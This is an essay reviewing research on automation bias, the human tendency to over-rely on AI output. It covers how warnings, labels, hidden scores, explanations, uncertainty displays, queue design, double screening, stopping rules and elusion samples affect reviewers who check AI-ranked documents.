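Chatbots often carry a similar caution, but most users may not need it. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* and found that awareness of AI mistakes was already high. Many respondents said they checked the output, for example against other online sources. People may check less than they say. In Pew's browsing data, they rarely clicked the sources cited in Google's AI summaries, although they could have checked the answers in other ways.

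In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) tested where a disclaimer should go. Fifty-two people rated short passages of advice about finance, health and AI. Each passage had no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end or a banner at the top. Placement made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.40 out of 5 for the bold version and 3.12 for passages with no disclaimer. People reported this influence even when there was no disclaimer to see, so those ratings are not useful evidence of a disclaimer's effect.

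Todkar's title says that disclaimers "create overconfidence", but the claim rests on comments from some participants that a disclaimer made the AI seem honest or aware of its limits. That reaction is plausible and would matter if it were common. The experiment couldn't measure overconfidence, because none of the passages was deliberately wrong and participants had no decision to make.

A general warning does not identify which items are wrong. It can help people tell the wrong items from the right ones only by making them look harder, and people who see the same warning above every list have little reason to look harder at any particular list.

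### A notice that the ranking leans one way

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested a much more specific message. They repeated the earlier election experiments on biased search results with 3,600 people in 39 countries, 86% of them in the United States. The candidates were David Cameron and Ed Miliband, rivals for prime minister in Britain's 2015 election. As before, everyone had access to the same 30 web pages, listed in one of three orders. Two lists each put the pages most favourable to one candidate first, and the third alternated between the candidates.

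A third of the participants saw no alert. Another third saw a banner that had a caution symbol, said the ranking was biased and named the candidate it favoured. The rest saw the same banner and a mark beside each result showing which candidate that page supported. Participants who got the alternating list saw a banner saying that the ranking did not appear to be biased.

The table covers the 800 people in each experiment who saw a biased list. The reported shift is vote manipulation power, and the net change is again a share of those 800.

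| | No alert | Banner | Banner and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported shift | 39.0% | 22.1% | 13.8% |
| Switched to the favoured candidate | 182 | 120 | 102 |
| Switched away from the favoured candidate | 29 | 32 | 50 |
| Net change | 19.1% | 11.0% | 6.5% |

The banner alone reduced the shift by over two fifths, and the banner and marks together reduced it by nearly two thirds. These are large effects for a few words and symbols. The differences between all three versions were statistically significant.

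The marks, but not the banner alone, also changed the pattern of clicks significantly. Without an alert, clicks dropped steeply down the list, with a correlation of −0.87 between a result's rank and its clicks. The correlation was −0.88 with the banner alone and −0.80 with the marks. Both clicks and reading time rose noticeably at the sixteenth result, where the marks switched from one candidate to the other, so people seem to have used the marks to find the opposing view.

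The banner alone reduced the shift without a significant change in clicks, so it probably worked differently. People may have read much the same pages but given them less weight. They may also have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly, since a banner about a bias strongly hints at the experiment's purpose.

Even after the most detailed alert, people on average still leaned towards the candidate the list favoured. In the experiment with marks, 13% of the people who saw a biased list switched to the favoured candidate and 6% switched away. Epstein and colleagues suggest that some people overcorrected by turning against the favoured candidate, because more people switched away when they saw the marks. But the alternating list is a better comparison, and about 10% of the people who saw it switched in each direction, so fewer people switched away from the favoured candidate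 with a biased list than with an alternating one.

Alternating the results worked better than any alert. Epstein and colleagues say that it eliminated the effect. With no alert, 23% of those who saw the alternating list still switched their vote, compared with 26% of those who saw a biased one. But the switches in the alternating group nearly cancelled out, with 52 people moving to Miliband and 39 to Cameron. A legal team reading a sample of emails to assess a case could similarly alternate between documents that help its client and documents that hurt. The method doesn't transfer to a search for every relevant document, because that search has no opposing sides to balance.

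Noticing the bias did not by itself protect people. Without an alert, the reported shift was 67.9% among people who mentioned the bias and 36.8% among the others. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people who spot a slant unaided may take it as an endorsement, thinking that a candidate must be good if even the search engine favours them. With the banner, the shift was slightly smaller among people who mentioned the bias (16.7%) than among the others (23.6%), but the margins of error overlap. The measure was also crude, because it counted only people who said that something about the results had bothered them and then used a word such as "biased" or "slanted".

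An alert like this is possible only if someone knows which way the ranking is biased. In this study, four people had rated every page in advance for how strongly it favoured each candidate. A review team that knew which documents its ranker had misplaced would move them, but a team might know about a general weakness without knowing every case. If an audit had shown that a ranker tends to put scanned letters or very short emails too low, the team could say so in a notice, and reviewers could be more careful with those documents. Epstein and colleagues propose a browser extension that would detect bias automatically and display the alerts, but people would then depend on a second automated system, which could also be wrong.

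General warnings may have much less effect. Epstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Ludolph and others in which people searched for information on vaccination. Warning people that they might come across misleading information had little or no effect on their knowledge and attitudes unless the warning came with clear factual information.

The experiment by Epstein and colleagues used the most biased lists the researchers could construct and lasted a single search. A document reviewer might see the same banner every day for weeks, and nobody has shown that its effect would last that long.

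### Labels on single items

A label can direct attention to the items that need it, but people may follow the label instead of judging the item. *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics* (Rieger, Draws and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to distinguish these effects. The study examined confirmation bias, the tendency to prefer information that supports what one already believes, rather than trust in a ranker. Participants with firm views on a topic such as school uniforms saw 12 search results, six for each side. Four results that agreed with the participant carried a label that warned of confirmation bias and suggested choosing another result.

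In some groups the software also hid each labelled result until the participant pressed a button. Other groups saw the labels on four results chosen at random, where the warning made no sense. The table shows the average share of clicks on results the participant agreed with, in two preregistered studies of 282 and 307 people.

| Labels | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 53% |
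| On agreeing results, which were hidden | 34% | 34% |
| On agreeing results, which stayed visible | – | 41% |
| On random results, which were hidden | 55% | 56% |

Labelling and hiding results that agreed with people's views clearly reduced clicks on them, but people avoided hidden results whether or not the label was appropriate. In the second study, a third of the results carried labels. These results received 12% of clicks when the software hid them and 24% when it did not. More than half of the people with hidden results never pressed the button to reveal one. They seem to have been avoiding the extra step rather than weighing the warning.

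Rieger and colleagues are more hopeful about labels that leave the result visible. They argue that people followed these labels when they were appropriate and ignored them when they were random. The averages support this claim but do not establish it, because the test for the difference gave a p-value of 0.02 and the researchers had set a threshold of 0.005 to account for testing ten hypotheses.

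Neither kind of label detectably affected how much people's opinions changed, possibly in part because people form opinions from the summaries. The researchers excluded participants who opened no results, but an unplanned analysis found that these participants had changed their opinions about as much as the others. A label that affects only what people open would not reduce the influence of the summaries.

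The results suggest that if review software collapsed documents it considered "probably irrelevant", reviewers would probably open fewer of them even if the labels were random. Each mistaken label could then become an omission error. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels that mark images in social media posts as AI-made, also reports that people kept relying on the labels when some of them were wrong.

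Labels can also affect how people judge items without one. Williams-Ceci and colleagues cite research by Pennycook and others in which people assumed that headlines without a warning label were accurate. If a tool marks its 50 least certain decisions, reviewers may treat all the others as settled. This would be reasonable if the tool's confidence reliably predicted its errors, but some language models' confidence does not.

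### Information about errors and reminders of responsibility

*Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) compared two messages that an employer might give to staff who use AI to select job applicants. The 93 participants, nearly all students, used a dashboard that scored ten applicants for each of two jobs, and chose five for each. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the pages about each applicant's background.

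One group received basic instructions. A second group also learned that an AI had produced the scores, that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. The third group read that European data protection law required them to verify the scores, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility message |
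|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed background pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds on interview transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

People who read the error warning opened nearly twice as many detailed pages for the first job and spent twice as long on the transcripts for the second. But only four of the 18 measures of checking differed significantly from those of the basic group. For the second job, all the significant increases were on the transcripts, where the planted errors did not show, and people warned only that errors occur have to guess where to look.

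The extra checking did not improve participants' choices. Those with basic instructions already chose, on average, more than four of the five correct applicants, so they had little room to improve, and a moderate effect could easily go undetected in groups of about 30. It would have been better to count the overrated and underrated applicants separately, because the total doesn't distinguish between catching the dashboard's errors and overruling its correct scores.

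People who read the error warning still rated their own decision-making more highly. This may be false reassurance, but two of the four questions behind the rating asked whether they had considered all the information and checked the dashboard's assessments, so the higher rating partly reflects the checking they had done.

The responsibility message had no significant effect on checking or choices, even though it made people feel more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that participants in experiments expect someone to evaluate them anyway, so the basic group may also have felt some responsibility. They also cite research in which performance improved when people had to answer for how they reached a decision, but not when they had to answer for its outcome.

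Seeing errors may teach people more than reading about them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people worked with an AI that drew diagrams and made mistakes 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. Those who saw more errors used it less. Kupfer and colleagues also cite studies of simulated process control in which people who had seen the system make errors during training later relied on it less.

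This kind of learning depends on noticing the errors. A faulty diagram is presumably easy to recognise, but in the annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants received no feedback and early errors made little difference. Reviewers see the irrelevant documents a ranker put at the top, but they never see its most serious mistakes, the relevant documents it put below the cutoff. Experience could therefore make them wary of commission errors and leave them unconcerned about omissions. The diagram experiment also mainly shows that people adjust their overall reliance on a system, which doesn't mean they use it well.

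### A legal duty to make people aware

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Suppliers must enable the people overseeing these systems to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is also the only cognitive bias the Act mentions.

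Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The supplier controls the interface and the instructions, but the organisation using the system controls workload, training and how accountable reviewers are for their decisions, all of which can affect automation bias. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles together imply a duty for the organisation as well.

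Some evidence suggests that awareness of automation bias helps. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study in which people who learned about the bias and received encouragement to check the system did better than people who received only a prompt to check. This is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions can't prevent the bias, since they could still reduce it. But the results from the hiring dashboard suggest that an official-sounding reminder can change how people feel without changing what they do.

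Laux and Ruschemeier worry that suppliers will treat the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias as a requirement to display a notice. They reject that reading because Article 14 of the EU AI Act says that oversight must be effective. On their interpretation, a supplier has to find out whether its measures work and could face a substantial fine for failing to make overseers aware of the bias.

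Proving such a failure would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind. A court could look for automation bias as evidence that people were unaware of it, but a single bad decision might have many causes. A pattern across many decisions would be more convincing, and an experiment would be even more so, though recreating the original working conditions would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials or check time stamps for signs of inattention. Time stamps alone are weak evidence, since the reviewers on Cormack's team at TREC worked very fast and still did well.

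A court would also need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose supplier promises that the selection rate for any group will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. An overseer might reasonably decide that these choices were fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind them to the supplier's formula. Accepting the software's selection could then count as automation bias or sound judgement, depending on the standard used. Document review has a milder version of this problem, since even experts disagree about which documents are relevant.

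The duty could also encourage too much distrust. Article 14 covers over-reliance but not the rejection of good advice, so a supplier that wants to be safe has a reason to make overseers suspicious of everything. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the supplier would not suffer from the resulting mistakes. They would harm the organisation using the system and the people it makes decisions about, such as a qualified applicant whom a wary reviewer rejected despite the software's correct recommendation.

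## Tests of interface and workflow changes

Warnings are meant to change how reviewers behave without changing the interface or workflow. A team can instead change what reviewers see before they decide, which documents they receive, or who checks the result. Researchers have tested most of the interface changes on tasks other than document review. They have tested several of the workflow changes on documents, but seldom to see whether those changes reduce automation bias.

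### Judging before seeing the score

The simplest change is to hide the relevance score until the reviewer has decided. This is a form of what medicine calls cognitive forcing, a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 online workers that tested three versions of cognitive forcing. For each photograph of a meal, people had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a suitable replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals. In one forcing version, people answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation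 immediately, or had no AI.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity, out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing its suggestion. But it made no real difference to overall accuracy, apparently because people also rejected more good advice. The totals imply that they followed correct suggestions about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. On those figures, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so people became somewhat better at telling the AI's correct suggestions from its wrong ones, and also more suspicious of it overall.

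This trade-off depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower their accuracy by about four percentage points. A team might still accept that if the AI's mistakes were much more harmful than the reviewers' own.

The three versions did not differ significantly, so there is little reason to choose the 30-second wait, which would add 83 hours to a review of 10,000 documents. Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than it helped others. They found this difference when they scored the full answer, which included both the ingredient and its replacement, but the two groups improved by similar amounts on the ingredient alone.

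Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the idea to AI-assisted writing and warns that too much disruption can make people perform worse or trust the system less.

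Guessing before reading made workers less accurate in Eickhoff's crowdsourcing experiment, the closest evidence from document review. Reviewers who are required to make a first judgement should therefore make it after reading the document.

The extra step should also apply to every decision. The annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues added work only when people disagreed with the AI, and they disagreed less.

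Hiding the score can add false alarms even when it works. In the lower part of the list in the earlier 10,000-document example, a reviewer who ignored the ranking would add about 24 false alarms for each extra relevant document. The team can use the scores afterwards to decide which marks to recheck, without counting the ranker's evidence twice. Hiding the score does little if reviewers can work it out from a document's place in the queue.

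### Explanations and highlighted passages

Some tools highlight the passage behind a high score or add a sentence of explanation. This is meant to help users recognize a bad score from the bad reason behind it. But explanations often make people agree more with the output whether it is right or wrong, as Kim and colleagues found with language models. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely study each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the system is competent.

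In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people may accept the answer without checking. An explanation should help when it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

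"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. In the first study, half of the participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

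The mazes came in three sizes, from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50. Without the highlighted route, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. The route made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but on the hardest ones it led people to accept fewer wrong answers and improved their accuracy. In later studies, explanations worked better when they took less effort to check. A highlighted route is easier to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right", which people have to trace for themselves.

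Larger rewards for accuracy also reduced overreliance on the AI in the maze tasks, whereas the bonus offered by Beck and colleagues did not reduce overreliance in their study. The results may differ because anyone can solve a maze by trying harder.

These explanations were unusually good because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, but a language model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. *AI Watchdog* cites a study that fits the effort account. In that study, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw partial solutions than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw complete solutions.

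In document review, explanations that highlight text should help more with commission errors than with omission errors. A highlighted sentence can show a reviewer in ten seconds that a 40-page contract mentions a disputed payment, or that the ranker has misread the sentence. To check a low score, the reviewer still has to read or search the whole contract, because no single passage can show that it never mentions the payment. Highlighting could also add omissions if reviewers stop reading outside the highlighted text. The maze experiments can't test this difference, because a maze has only one right exit and a route can prove which one it is.

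Links to sources can also falsely reassure people who never open them. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI search to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. References increased trust about as much when their links were broken or invented as when they were valid. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that sources made people rely less on wrong answers. But Li and Aral asked only how much people trusted an answer and whether they would share it. Participants therefore had little reason to check the links, and sources may still help people who do.

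### Showing uncertainty

An uncertainty display is meant to show people where checking is most needed. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) first measured the problem. Ninety people compared pairs of cars to find which had more cargo space for its length, some using an ordinary search engine and the others using a search tool built on the language model GPT-3.5.

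People using the language model took 1.6 minutes per comparison, while those using the search engine took 3.4, and the two groups were about equally accurate on the first four pairs. The fifth pair included a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong. On that pair, 93% of the search engine group chose correctly, compared with 47% of the language model group. Nobody searched again after receiving a wrong answer, and the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

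In a second experiment, 120 people compared three pairs of cars using a tool based on an older model, GPT-3. One group saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. Another group also saw the more probable measurements in green. The published version, by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), also reports the number of extra searches.

| | No colours | Red only | Red and green |
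|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice on the misleading pair | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Searches per easy pair | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Searches on the misleading pair | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Accuracy on the misleading pair more than doubled, and most of the extra searching happened where it was useful. On the easy pairs, people who saw both colours were slightly slower than those who saw none, while red alone caused no clear delay. This is much better than a general warning could achieve, because the colour marked a particular number that people could check with one more search.

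The test was also close to a best case, because the researchers gave the model correct measurements for everything except the first search on the third pair, so the errors were likely to appear in red. Even then, over 40% of people chose the wrong car. Spatharioti and colleagues caution that a model's probabilities don't necessarily match how often it is right. In the earlier relevance experiments, Qwen's confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers, so colours based on it would not have helped people tell them apart.

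Other displays have been less effective. In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's percentage confidence when it was uncertain did no better than people who saw only the explanation. Li and Aral found that coloured highlighting lowered trust in an answer whether it marked high or low confidence. They did not measure whether people made better decisions, so their result doesn't contradict the car experiment, but it suggests that a display meant to direct attention can also make people distrust everything on the screen.

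A ranker could mark documents that score near the border between relevant and irrelevant. That might help reviewers use their time well, but it would miss the worst errors. A relevant document at rank 8,000 has a very low score, so it would go unmarked and look safely irrelevant.

### Shuffling and mixing the queue

Showing documents in random order prevents reviewers from inferring a document's score from its position. It is one of the few changes that researchers have tested on people who judge documents for relevance. When Sakai and colleagues tried it, random order didn't slow assessors down or reduce their agreement, but their assessors read every document. A team that stops reading at a cutoff can't shuffle the whole collection without losing the benefit of ranking. In the running example, finding 400 of the 500 relevant documents takes 1,000 readings in ranked order and about 8,000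 in random order.

Another option is to use the ranker to choose each batch and then shuffle the documents within it. This adds no reading because reviewers will read the whole batch anyway. It hides differences in rank within a batch, but reviewers can still guess that early batches contain a higher proportion of relevant documents than later ones.

Best-first order may also lead reviewers to rely too much on the system, because they see its strengths first. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. Their own trial found no such effect, but it was short, and a reviewer may see hundreds of good documents before the first obvious mistake.

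Adding low-ranked documents to the queue would make position a less reliable clue to relevance. If a team mixed 250 random documents from the lower 9,000 into the top 1,000, reviewers would have 25% more to read, and the added documents would include only about three relevant ones on average. The main benefit would have to come from reviewers paying more attention because they couldn't tell which group a document came from.

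Nobody has shown that this happens. Roegiest and Cormack's experiment with mixed sets provides evidence about contrast between documents, but it did not test whether mixing reduces trust in a ranker. Low-scoring documents in the queue seemed to confuse the Irish barristers, so a team that mixes its queue should tell reviewers that it has added documents, but not which ones.

### Two reviewers

In systematic reviews, two people often screen every abstract independently. *Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2024), a guide from the maker of the widely used screening tool Covidence, recommends that neither person see the other's vote. It warns that a second reviewer who checks decisions already made will introduce bias. It takes less work to have the second person independently screen only a sample, perhaps 10% to 20% of the abstracts.

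Two reviewers who can't see each other's decisions are still both exposed to the ranking if they work from the same sorted queue. In the running example, the ranker placed 100 relevant documents too low. The table shows how many of these a pair of reviewers would find if their mistakes were unrelated and the team kept every document that either accepted.

| Who reads the low-ranked documents | Relevant documents found, out of 100 |
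|---|---|
| One reviewer, ranked order | 50 |
| Two reviewers, both ranked order | 75 |
| One reviewer, shuffled order | 80 |
| Two reviewers, one ranked and one shuffled | 90 |
| Two reviewers, both shuffled | 96 |

On these assumptions, two people reading in ranked order find fewer of the documents the ranker missed than one person who reads without the ranking. Real pairs would do worse than those in the table, because some documents are hard for everyone. The second reading also doubles the labour and adds false alarms, so a team might reserve it for a sample or for the documents just above the cutoff.

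Beck and colleagues point out that when two reviewers have seen the same machine suggestion, their agreement can hide automation bias. For an independent check, a team needs to hide the score and rank as well as the other reviewer's vote. Double screening is standard practice, but no experiment described here has compared pairs who could see a ranking with pairs who could not.

### Deciding when to stop

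A stopping rule sets in advance the conditions for ending a review, so a tired or overconfident reviewer can't stop just because they think the remaining records are irrelevant. According to Covidence, some teams use its relevance ranking to decide when to stop, while others screen every record.

*Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (Stevenson and Bin-Hezam, 2023) surveys proposed rules for deciding when to stop a review. The simplest ends the review after a run of irrelevant documents, such as 50 in a row. The "knee" method plots the number of relevant documents found against the number read, and stops where the curve flattens sharply. Both are easy to use, but neither estimates the recall the team has reached.

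Both also depend on the reviewer's decisions. Suppose the reviewer has read the top 1,000 documents in the running example, and the remaining 100 relevant ones are spread evenly through the other 9,000. A reviewer who recognises every relevant document has a 57% chance of finding none in the next 50, and one who recognises only half of them has a 76% chance. False alarms would restart the count and delay the stop. So a reviewer who expects nothing of value further down the list can trigger the rule by missing relevant documents, and then take the stop as confirmation that there were none.

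Other stopping rules use a random sample to estimate recall. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that a common version stops too early. The team checks its estimate after every batch and stops the first time the estimate reaches the target. Because estimates vary by chance, the team tends to stop when the estimate is too high. In the paper's simplest example, a team with a target of 50% recall and a sample of ten relevant documents would achieve about 45% on average.

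Cormack and Grossman's "target" method avoids this. The team reads random documents until it has found ten relevant ones, then goes through the ranked list until all ten have appeared. If the part of the list it has read contained less than 70% of the relevant documents, the chance of all ten being there would be below 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The team can therefore be more than 95% confident that recall is at least 70%.

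This guarantee can require a lot of reading, because the team must continue if even one sampled document is near the bottom of the list. Lewis and colleagues found that a larger sample usually reduces the total work. With 100 relevant documents in the sample, a team can stop after 78 of them have appeared and still be 95% confident of 70% recall. In the running example, the ten-document version would take about 6,300 readings on average, and the 100-document version about 3,000. Finding the larger sample takes 2,000 readings instead of 200, but it saves far more later.

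These rules guarantee that the relevant documents reach a reviewer, who may still reject them. They also assume that people have labelled the sample correctly. Random mistakes in the target method's sample would mainly make the team read more documents to find its ten. But if reviewers overlooked the same unusual documents that the ranker ranks low, their ten examples would all be easy ones, which appear early in the ranking, and the review would stop too soon. Researchers have mostly tested stopping rules by replaying old relevance judgements, which a live ranking can't influence.

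### What an elusion sample can miss

An elusion sample checks the documents below the cutoff directly. Suppose a team stops after the top 1,000 documents, having found all 400 relevant ones there. The 9,000 unread documents contain another 100, so true recall is 80%. The team reads a random sample of 300 from the unread pile. If reviewers recognise a share *h* of the relevant documents, the chance that they report none is about

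$$\left(1 - \frac{100\,h}{9{,}000}\right)^{300}$$

The team estimates how many relevant documents are left by scaling up what it finds in the sample. The table leaves out false alarms, which could be removed by checking again.

| Relevant documents recognised | Chance of reporting none | Average estimate of relevant documents left | Recall implied by that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5% | 100 | 80% |
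| 80% | 6.9% | 80 | 83% |
| 50% | 19% | 50 | 89% |

A careful reviewer would wrongly report a clean sample about once in 29 attempts. A reviewer who recognises half of the relevant documents, the rate assumed earlier for someone who expects little from low-ranked documents, would do so about once in five. Reviewers of an elusion sample may expect even less, as the Irish barristers perhaps did.

Finding no relevant documents in a sample is also weaker evidence when reviewers miss some of them. If reviewers recognise every relevant document, finding none in a sample of 300 lets the team say with 95% confidence that no more than about 90 remain. If they recognise only half, the limit rises to about 180, and recall could be as low as 69%. Doubling the sample to 600 would bring the chance of a false all-clear back to about 3.5%, but the estimate would still average half the true number.

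Repeated checks increase the risk of a false all-clear. A team might draw up to five separate samples during a review and stop at the first in which reviewers find no relevant documents. If the number of relevant documents left hardly changes between samples, the chance of a false all-clear is about 16% with perfect reviewers and 65% with reviewers who recognise half of the relevant documents.

The team should therefore mix the sample with high-ranked documents and have reviewers read the combined set without seeing scores, ranks or earlier decisions. Adding 300 documents from the top 1,000 raises the share of relevant documents in the set from about 1% to about 21%, so reviewers can no longer assume that the next document is irrelevant. This means rereading 300 documents, but the team can compare the new decisions with the original ones to check how consistent they are.

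Mixing may make a borderline document look weaker beside strong ones. To check for this, the team can add some relevant documents that the ranker scored low but someone found another way, such as by keyword search. If reviewers recognise only 12 of 20, for example, the team has reason to be cautious about a sample in which reviewers find nothing relevant. Relevant documents from the top of the list would be a poorer test because they are probably easier to recognise.
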